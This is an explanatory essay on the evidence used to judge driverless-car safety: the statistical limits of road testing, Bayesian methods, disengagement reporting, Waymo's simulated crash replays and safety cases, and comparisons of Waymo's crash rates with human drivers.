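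Proving that a car meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours is harder than proving that it is safer than human drivers, and it is practically impossible by driving alone. The zero-failure rule would require 3 billion hours of driving without a failure. At an assumed 20 miles an hour, a fleet covering 4 million miles a week would need nearly 290 years, and its software could not change in that time.

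NASA engineers made this argument long before driverless taxis existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would still take 114 years on average, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

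Recording how the failure rate falls as engineers fix bugs, then extending the trend, is unlikely to save a developer time, because bugs that cause rare failures are slow to show up. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Zhao and colleagues also reject safety claims based on extending the trend in how often test drivers take over from driverless cars.

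Having separate teams write several versions of the software, then taking a vote among their outputs, doesn't solve the problem either. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that proving independence at these levels would take the same impossible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence: trends in failure rates, long periods of testing, mathematical models of a system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these sources could support a stronger claim than any one alone, but not a claim at the highest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also treats ultra-high reliability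 as very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

Software may still be this reliable. A program may already contain no dangerous faults, but its developers would have no practical way to learn this from operation alone.

The death rate of human drivers is near the edge of what testing can establish. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for anything below one failure per 10 million hours. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, American drivers have about 3.3 deaths in that time, just short of ultrareliability, while a car that was 80% safer would qualify. This is why a fleet of thousands of cars may be able to prove within a few years that it is safer than human drivers, but can't prove that it meets the aviation limit.

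### Starting with what engineers already know

Before a car first drives, its developers usually have reasons to trust it, such as simulation results or checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. The calculations so far leave out this evidence. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses such earlier knowledge as a probability and updates it as new evidence arrives.

The ordinary Bayesian method requires a full "prior distribution", which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify so much detail, and when failures are rare, the details they invent can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this level". The assessor then uses the least favorable answer that any prior distribution consistent with that statement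 would give.

Zhao and colleagues apply it to a company that aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the company has succeeded. The goal is to become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

In the least favorable case, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets its target, with a rate of 0.0109, and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds in the car's favor are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The good car is more likely to complete n miles without a death, so a clean record multiplies the odds by e^((1.09 − 0.0109) × n), with n in hundreds of millions of miles. The distance needed is therefore

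n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (1.09 − 0.0109) ≈ 0.69

or about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| Confidence in the target before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how much the answer depends on the starting confidence. Even in the 90% case, the road test is quite weak evidence, because a car no safer than human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. The test raises confidence only from 90% to 95%.

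The level of the target has surprisingly little effect on the distance required. If the assessor were 90% confident only that the car was ten times safer than human drivers, the distance would rise from 69 million miles to about 76 million. But no amount of failure-free driving could then show that the car was more than ten times safer, because the assessor began with no evidence for a higher level of safety.

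So the 90% needs a solid basis. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that proved safe after long use. For a new kind of driving software, there may be few such systems to look at. The worked case also assumes that the car, its surroundings and its failure rate stay the same during the test, but regular updates undermine this assumption.

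A single death can eliminate the advantage. After one death, the same method requires nearly 1.6 billion miles in the 90% case, up from 69 million, while the ordinary rule requires about 435 million. The increase is so large because the assessor has not ruled out that a car meeting the target would be almost perfect, with one death in a quadrillion miles. A death in such a car would be nearly impossible, so in the least favorable case it is overwhelming evidence that the car missed its target. An assessor with good reason to think that even an excellent car would sometimes be in a fatal crash could add that to the starting assumptions and get a less extreme answer.

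An estimate meant to be conservative can also turn out too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst case for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, may be too optimistic for another, such as what the average rate will be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) identifies a related problem with vague records. If a log counts a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic result.

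### When old miles may count for new software

Counting all the miles driven before an update is risky if the update introduced a fault, but starting again from zero discards useful evidence. Zhao and colleagues worked out a compromise in which the weight given to the old miles depends on how confident an assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles in the example above without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% sure of this, the new version needs about 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

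That last figure means a car with a good history seems to need more testing than one with none. This is because there was 90% confidence that the old version met a very demanding target, but there is only an 80% chance that the new version is no worse than the old one. More miles driven by the old version cannot remove the other 20%. In the least favorable case, the old version was extremely reliable and the update made it unreliable. If the assessor has separate evidence that the new version meets the target, assessing it from scratch may take fewer miles.

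The same calculation applies to a new city or season. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After the car completes 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor is 84.4% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failure raises that confidence to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less.

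The figure of an eighth depends on the numbers chosen for the example, so it does not apply generally. The 2026 paper leaves software updates to later work, but the principle is useful for them too. Miles driven before an update should count for more when a company can show that the change is small and leaves the safety-critical parts alone. A corrected street map might qualify. A completely retrained driving network probably would not, unless a separate, unchanged safety system prevented most of the dangerous failures.

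Salako and Muhammad describe another approach, "confidence bootstrapping", which limits the harm if the initial confidence was mistaken. A company releases a system in stages and predicts only a limited period of safe operation at each one. The early stages expose few people to the risk, and each stage completed safely supports a stronger prediction for the next.

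## What evidence can be had before people are removed?

Before a company can apply to run a commercial service in California, it must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the zero-failure rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would support a claim of fewer than 60 crashes per million miles, a limit about 30 times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers. A company therefore has to justify removing the driver mostly with other evidence, much of which it gathers while the driver is still in the seat.

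### Takeovers by test drivers

The most visible evidence has been the count of "disengagements", the moments when a test car stops driving itself. California has required companies to report them every year since 2014. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) quotes the state's definition, which covers when the system detects a failure and when "safe operation" requires the driver to take "immediate manual control". The law doesn't clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation", so companies have had to interpret both.

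Engineers can learn a lot from these events by working out what the software got wrong each time, but ranking companies by them is a mistake. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in a year, and the department says the reports are not meant for comparing companies. The reports omit simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and any service run under a deployment permit. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that they don't give the type of road, and that some companies leave out takeovers they later judge unnecessary.

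Ranking companies by how rarely their drivers take over can favor software that would crash more often. In an invented example, Company A tells its drivers to step in whenever they have any doubt, and they take over 40 times per 100,000 miles. One in 20 of those takeovers prevents a collision, for a total of two collisions prevented. Company B's drivers wait longer and take over ten times in the same distance, but half of their takeovers prevent a collision, for a total of five. Company B looks four times better by takeover rate, although its software would have crashed two and a half times as often. A public ranking would also reward companies for telling their drivers to wait.

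Cruise's miles per disengagement rose 134% in 2019, yet its technology chief, Kyle Vogt, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use (Claims Journal, 2020). *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that accurate data can still fail to support the claims people make with them. A fair ranking of companies by disengagements would need similar roads, known mileage and the same recording rules for every company.

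California has dropped the requirement because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report takeovers that follow a malfunction or a loss of performance that keeps the system from driving reliably. This excludes many precautionary takeovers, but it may also exclude some important ones. If a driver steps in because working software has misjudged where a pedestrian is going, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

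### What would have happened without the driver?

We learn more from a takeover if we know how it would have ended without the driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how Waymo estimates this. Waymo starts its driving software from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, feeds in the recorded sensor data, and simulates what the car would have done next. It then checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with anyone else's recorded position.

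An overlap in simulation doesn't always mean the cars would have crashed. The driver behind was reacting to a car under human control and might have braked if that car had behaved differently. Waymo therefore also simulates the other road users where necessary, using a model of ordinary human behavior. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this model as still under development.

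In 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, Waymo counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 really happened and 29 occurred only in simulated replays. Counting only the real ones would have missed 62% of the total. However, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* cites an estimate that only about one in five of Google and Waymo's reported manual takeovers prevented a collision.

These estimates depend on how realistically the simulated people behave. If simulated drivers brake more promptly than real ones, the simulation will miss some crashes. Simulations can also overstate the danger. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches, whereas two existing programs for generating crash scenarios had vehicles mostly accelerating into the test car. Engineers who relied on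 such programs could prepare a car for collisions it will rarely face.

### Staged tests on tracks and in simulation

On a test track, engineers can have a dummy pedestrian step out from behind a van and repeat the test until the car handles it. The brakes, tires and sensors are real, so track tests are good for checking a simulator's physics. But each test takes time to set up, and the developers usually know the scenarios in advance.

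Simulation allows software to be tested in a wide variety of situations. Waymo uses thousands of simulated situations that would probably require urgent braking or steering, drawn from human crash records, recordings of everyday driving, and its own road tests. This is a good way to compare software versions because each one faces the same situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a release that braked earlier but had more simulated collisions than the previous release. Engineers could then investigate the increase before putting the new release on the road.

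A perfect score would show only that the car can handle the situations in the collection. To check its collection for gaps, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers on real roads, all involving an unexpected move by another road user. The collection had no matching scenario for 106 of them, or 25%. Waymo added scenarios to cover them, but the next few hundred events might have revealed more gaps. If the share of new events without a match fell from 25% to 1% over successive reviews, the company would have a much better reason to trust its test results.

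### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Deaths are too rare for test driving to reveal much about them, so Waymo also tested its software in simulations of past fatal crashes involving human drivers. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed. They then replaced one driver at a time with the software, but only drivers of cars and other light vehicles on mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour. This left 91 drivers to replace in 72 crashes.

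In 52 simulations, the software replaced the "initiator", whose unexpected move, such as running a red light, started the sequence. In the other 39, it replaced the "responder", who had to react to that move.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, in some cases, data recorders in the vehicles. Its staff didn't know the client was Waymo or what the reconstructions were for, so they had no reason to favor the software. But Waymo ran the simulations on its own platform and employed all six authors. Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) noted that the paper was not an independent assessment.

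Simply replacing the human driver with the software could avoid the crash through timing alone, because someone driving 20 miles an hour over the limit reaches an intersection sooner than software that obeys it. For most crashes, the team chose the software's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They also started its vehicle far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range.

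Some other assumptions made the test harder for the software. The team assumed that the other driver never braked or swerved, and when they didn't know the timing of a yellow light, they tried several timings and kept the worst result. Such software can behave slightly differently each time it runs, so they also ran every case five times and kept the worst outcome. No case ended in a crash on some runs but not on others.

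Other assumptions may have helped it. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, the simulation left out most of the surrounding traffic, and the team simulated only one version of each crash even though police records leave a lot uncertain. A half-second difference could have turned some narrow misses at intersections into crashes, or the reverse.

| Role the software took | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
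|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three crashes that the software left unchanged, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four it made less severe, someone turned left across the car's path. In one of these four, the software reduced the car's impact speed from 51 to 29 miles an hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%.

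The 100% result is less informative than the lower one. The human initiators mostly ran red lights, drifted out of their lanes or pulled out when they should have waited, and we would expect software that obeys signals and keeps to its lane to avoid these mistakes. The danger is that the software will make mistakes people don't, and a collection of human crashes contains none of those. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

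The 82% result is a better test of skill, but it is based on only 39 cases. If we treat them as a random sample of such crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 91%. The study also doesn't cover freeways, which Waymo now drives on.

Many of the original drivers were impaired, so outperforming them is a fairly low standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared the software with the model of a sober, attentive driver described earlier. It covered the 16 responder cases in which the software had to brake or swerve urgently. The software avoided 12 of these crashes and the model avoided 10. The difference is only two crashes, and Waymo built the model used for comparison.

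The model also started each emergency at the speed and position the software had chosen. In 20 other responder cases, the software avoided the crash through ordinary driving, such as slowing down early. Counting those 20 for both, the software avoids 32 of the 39 crashes, and an attentive person who took over only for the emergency avoids 30. Most of the benefit therefore came from careful driving before the emergency, and faster reactions added a little.

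### Near misses and hard braking

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they provide evidence sooner. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking during testing. The version the DMV proposed in February 2026 counts braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour if the car decelerates at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles an hour).

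If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, it would take about 96,000 miles to record the 96 events needed to estimate that rate to within 20%. Estimating the rate of deaths to the same precision would take 8.8 billion miles.

Hard braking is an ambiguous sign of how safely a car drives. It may be the right response when a child runs into the road, and a car that failed to detect the child would record no hard braking. A company could also reduce its count of these events by making the software brake less readily. Engineers need to check whether the danger in each event was real and whether the car could have slowed down sooner.

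The California measure also has gaps. Its threshold is close to the one Scanlon and colleagues used for urgent braking, but it leaves out sharp steering, which they counted, and all braking on slower city streets, where pedestrians are often most at risk.

### Listing what could go wrong

Some dangers are too rare to appear even as near misses. Engineers can still find some of them through hazard analysis, which traces each harm in the lists described earlier to its causes. Slides by Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, divide hazards into architectural, behavioral and in-service operational ones. A failed computer would be an architectural hazard, misjudging a gap in traffic would be a behavioral one, and bad advice from a remote assistant would be an in-service operational one.

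This method can uncover a dangerous fault before it ever occurs. Engineers can tell from a wiring diagram, for example, whether one broken cable would disable both the main computer and its backup. But they can only analyze hazards they think of. To prevent the Cruise dragging incident this way, someone would have had to imagine a person trapped under the car after it stopped. Hazard lists are also harder to check for completeness than scenario collections, because there may be no road events to compare them with.

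### Building a safety case

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* uses the unreasonable-risk test. It requires a company's description of its safety case to cover faults, the limits of a working system, artificial intelligence, cyberattack and daily operations. For driverless cars, the description must also give the average and maximum delays in the link to remote assistants and explain how the company tested its operations with those delays.

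The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is good enough. A careful safety case also lists its "defeaters", the findings that would disprove a claim or remove the reason for believing it. The table shows a simplified, invented case for removing the test driver from a taxi service in one district, in dry weather, on streets with speed limits up to 35 miles an hour.

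| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car rarely causes a crash | 300,000 supervised miles in the district, with a replay of every takeover and no injury crashes, real or simulated | A replay that ends in an injury, or simulated drivers who react faster than real ones |
| It handles other people's mistakes at least as well as an attentive driver | 2,000 simulated scenarios, with a sample repeated on a track | Many new road events that match no scenario |
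| It can stop safely after a fault | Track tests that disable each sensor, computer and brake circuit in turn | A fault it doesn't detect, or a stop across a fire station's exit |
| It stays safe when remote help is late | Drills with the connection cut and with every car requesting help at once | Cars that block an intersection while they wait |
| The public will ride in the version the company tested | A record of every software change | An update that nobody has assessed |

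By the zero-failure rule, 300,000 miles without an injury crash supports a claim of fewer than 10 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, so even there the company would need about 450,000 such miles to show that its car was better than human drivers. It could drive the extra distance or argue that the scenario and fault tests make up the difference. An assessor should be skeptical of that argument if all the tests use the same simulator, because one flaw in it could weaken several claims.

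The case also applies only to this district. To operate at night, the company needs new evidence for at least the first two claims, because darkness affects what the sensors detect and how other people behave.

### How UL 4600, Waymo and Aurora approach it

UL 4600, the autonomous-vehicle standard, leaves each company to define "safe". Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) makes the absence of unreasonable risk the main goal for the company's own service. Its framework for setting pass marks considers how severe a crash could be, the car's role in the conflict, and whether the driving system is working normally. A separate credibility assessment examines whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims.

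Waymo also treats its safety case as needing continual revision. Waymo (2023) lists a new city and a new type of vehicle as reasons for another assessment. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), an outside summary, describes the process as designing for safety, then reaching an acceptable prediction of safety, and then gaining confidence as the cars operate.

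Aurora, the driverless-truck company, puts more emphasis on the organization behind the vehicle. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* describes a framework that combines several overlapping industry standards with requirements for the truck, company-wide processes, and a system for managing safety in daily operations. This makes sense because a poorly maintained truck can be dangerous even if its driving software is good.

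A passenger can't use any of these approaches to find out which company is safest. As Lin and colleagues point out, a safety case is an argument that a single system is acceptable. Two companies could both make a convincing case even if one had twice the crash rate of the other.

### Can a company judge its own case?

A company that writes its own safety case already knows what conclusion it wants. It chooses the scenarios, builds the simulator and decides when it has enough evidence. Regulators often rely on its account. In Sweden, applicants for a test permit set their own criteria for what is safe enough, according to *Mutual Benefit*. California asks companies to describe how their evidence supports the safety case. It doesn't ask for all the evidence, which the DMV says can be "highly technical and voluminous".

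Companies reply that outsiders can check their work. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, the firm that audited its remote assistance, had also audited its safety-case program. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies, according to a Waymo statement quoted by CleanTechnica (2025). Waymo says the audit confirmed that the program follows industry guidance.

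This is useful evidence that Waymo has a serious process and follows it, but it doesn't show that the conclusions are right. TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's program for working with first responders before that announcement, but the month after it, dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo during the San Francisco power cut.

A deeper check would require outsiders to test the claims. Lin and colleagues say this is difficult because the company has the best data but also an interest in the result, while independent researchers usually have much less data. The Chandler study suggests a partial solution, because the people who prepared its test cases didn't know whose software would be tested. An outside laboratory could go further by keeping a set of scenarios secret and running the company's software on them just before launch.

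Tracked indicators are another safeguard. The company attaches a measurable limit to each claim before launch and keeps checking it afterward. In the invented district, for example, it might promise to put test drivers back if more than 5% of new near misses match no scenario, or if a car blocks an emergency vehicle. Setting the limit before launch makes a breach harder to explain away, especially if the company has given the limit to a regulator.

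### Has early evidence predicted later performance?

Waymo's early evidence agreed with its later results. In the Chandler simulations, its software avoided all 16 crashes with pedestrians and all four with cyclists. On real roads, Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes with both groups than its human benchmark. The real and simulated contacts in its 2019 driving all carried a low risk of injury, and its first million driverless miles produced no reported injuries.

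This is encouraging but fairly loose support. The Chandler study covered fatal crashes, while the later figures cover injuries of all kinds, in more cities and with newer software. A million miles is also a short distance for judging injuries. The company's preparations did not prevent the flood of requests for help during the power cut. Those requests depended on how the whole fleet behaved, not just on how well each car drove.

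*Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) argues that companies should combine road results with other ways of estimating safety. Publishing those estimates before launch would let outsiders check their accuracy. Waymo already predicts collisions using what it calls simulated deployments, so it could publish the number it expects in each new city before it removes the drivers. If it predicted four collisions in the first million driverless miles and ten occurred, the prediction would almost certainly have been too low. If the true average were four, ten or more collisions would occur less than 1% of the time.

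## What does the record of driverless vehicles show?

On the city streets where they run, Waymo's cars hurt far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The size of the gap depends on who counts the crashes and which human drivers they compare against. We know much less about other companies, because most don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Crash rates also don't count dangerous driving that ends without a collision.

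### Injuries on Waymo's streets

Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Of its 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, about 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes the reduction in crashes as both a number and a percentage. Dividing the number by the percentage gives the approximate counts below.

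| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

A crash counts if it hurts anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, no matter who caused it. The figures for human drivers come from state police records and traffic counts. They cover only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road being compared, which don't include freeways.

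The comparison counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes to avoid overstating Waymo's risk. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. When a Waymo and a human driver collide, Waymo's count goes up by one. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make its cars look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are.

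Most of the improvement comes from intersection and single-vehicle crashes, which usually start with someone's mistake. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 72. The gap is narrower for front-to-rear injury crashes. Waymo had 88, compared with 169 for human drivers, and these now make up almost half of all its injury crashes.

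### Three serious crashes

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, and luck could have made that count somewhat higher or lower. Under the Poisson model described earlier, if the average were 0.6 crashes, three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If the average were 8.8, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Compared with the expected 57.9 crashes, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

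The count of three serious crashes could also rise. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a serious injury or death, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with a range of 77% to 96%. The difference from human drivers would remain statistically significant unless more than 40 serious crashes were missing.

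In earlier editions of the data, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than expected, or 92% (December 2025), and then 47 fewer, or 94% (March 2026). Both results imply about three actual crashes, although the expected number rose from 38 to 58. The steady count is plausible because, at its earlier rate of three for every 38 expected, Waymo would have had only one or two more crashes, and there was about a 20% chance of none. The newest crashes are also probably the most likely to lack a police report.

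### An outside count from the same crash reports

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used the same federal crash reports, from July 2021 to December 2024, but decided for themselves which crashes to count. This matters because driverless companies had to report any contact that caused damage, while human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. Waymo estimates that each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

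The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 records, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded events on private property, events that weren't crashes (such as a parking-lot gate hitting a car) and crashes in which a person was driving, which left 736. Three authors read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and all three discussed any disagreements. They counted 159 such crashes, including those they marked "maybe", and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver.

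Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
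| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result. It is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21.1 million miles there and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers.

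Adjusting for the mix of cities hardly changes the result. Most of the human miles were in Phoenix and Los Angeles, while a third of Waymo's were in San Francisco, where the human crash rate is lower. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes, which makes Waymo's rate 67% lower.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers. This is very close to Waymo's own figure, but it is based on only 14 Waymo crashes. In another seven, the severity of any injury was unknown. If all seven were counted as injury crashes, and no unknown cases were added for human drivers, Waymo's rate would still be 72% lower.

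Some of the smaller categories are less reassuring. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Companies had to report even trivial contact with a cyclist. Waymo's larger record is better evidence. It shows nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

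IIHS judged the crashes in its study independently, but it relied on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) tested how much company descriptions leave out. It used a language model to classify crashes from the descriptions, then compared the results with other fields in the same federal reports. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model classified 20 as too minor to report to police, in every case because the description didn't mention the airbag. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way.

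A human reader might do better than the model, and Teoh and colleagues counted every airbag crash without relying on the description. Still, the recorded points of contact are a safer basis for judging who hit whom. Jang used them for the more severe rear-end crashes and found that driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one.

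Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended each other, although the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. If driverless cars were hit so often because they brake without warning, that rate should be higher than it is between other drivers. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often. The lopsided ratio of being hit to hitting others therefore seems to come mainly from how rarely the cars hit anyone.

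### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. In a study led by Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, Waymo's cars had no bodily-injury claims over 3.8 million miles and 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers. A second study, covering 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

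The second study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo's reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the main result is unlikely to come from comparing a modern fleet with old cars.

Liability claims depend partly on blame, so a car that other people hit will do better on claims than in a count of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues thought that the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, a reporter's review of 45 such crashes for Understanding AI, reached a similar conclusion. In the crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault, a front wheel came off a car in Austin, and the car skidded to a stop, leaving its passenger with a minor injury. Driving software can't prevent every mechanical failure, so a fleet also depends on the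 people who maintain it.

Waymo worked with Swiss Re on these studies, so they aren't fully independent either. Quartz (2026) reported that critics want more outside evaluation, since much of the available data comes from the company. But Waymo would have to understate injuries in federal reports, describe its crashes too favorably and somehow discourage claims for all three methods to mislead in the same direction. The weak point is mileage, which all three methods take from Waymo.

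### Why San Francisco has two human crash rates

The two sources differ most in their injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use, although both are meant to describe ordinary human driving.

Part of the gap comes from a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Teoh and colleagues make no such correction, because they had already removed the driverless crashes that people probably wouldn't report.

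Another part comes from which streets each source covers. Waymo's cars go where passengers want to go, which is mostly the denser and more dangerous parts of a city. The company therefore divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and gives more weight to the cells where its cars drive most. Waymo (2025) reports that this raised its human benchmarks by 18% to 29%, with the largest increase for injury crashes. These figures are averages across its cities through July 2024, so the effect in San Francisco alone may differ.

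Most of the remaining gap between the two figures probably comes from the area covered. Waymo uses crash and traffic data for the counties where it operates. Teoh and colleagues use data for the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, although Waymo's driverless cars were then mostly in San Francisco. Working from the lower figure to the higher one shows roughly how much each difference contributes.

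| Step | Human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes across the urban area | 1.27 |
| Smaller area, and other differences in data and dates (2.8 times as high) | 3.5 |
| More weight for the streets where Waymo drives (1.29 times as high) | 4.6 |
| Unreported crashes added (divide by 0.68) | 6.7 |

The 2.8 is what remains after the two known adjustments, so it may include errors in the data. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal mileage figures for San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, perhaps because of a mistake or a new reporting method.

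Waymo's adjustments for location are sensible, because a taxi in central San Francisco should be compared with other cars there. The correction for unreported crashes is less certain, because it is a national estimate and Waymo acknowledges that reporting rates may vary by place. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 4.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 85% below it instead of the published 90%. Even against the IIHS benchmark of 1.27, Waymo's rate would be 47% lower.

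This also helps to explain why Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% reduction in all crashes in San Francisco. Waymo notes that California police records leave out many crashes that only damage property. In the IIHS data, 53% of human drivers' crashes in San Francisco involved injuries, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which is what we'd expect if minor crashes were missing from the California records. For injury crashes only, they found a 76% reduction in San Francisco, although Waymo had just five such crashes there.

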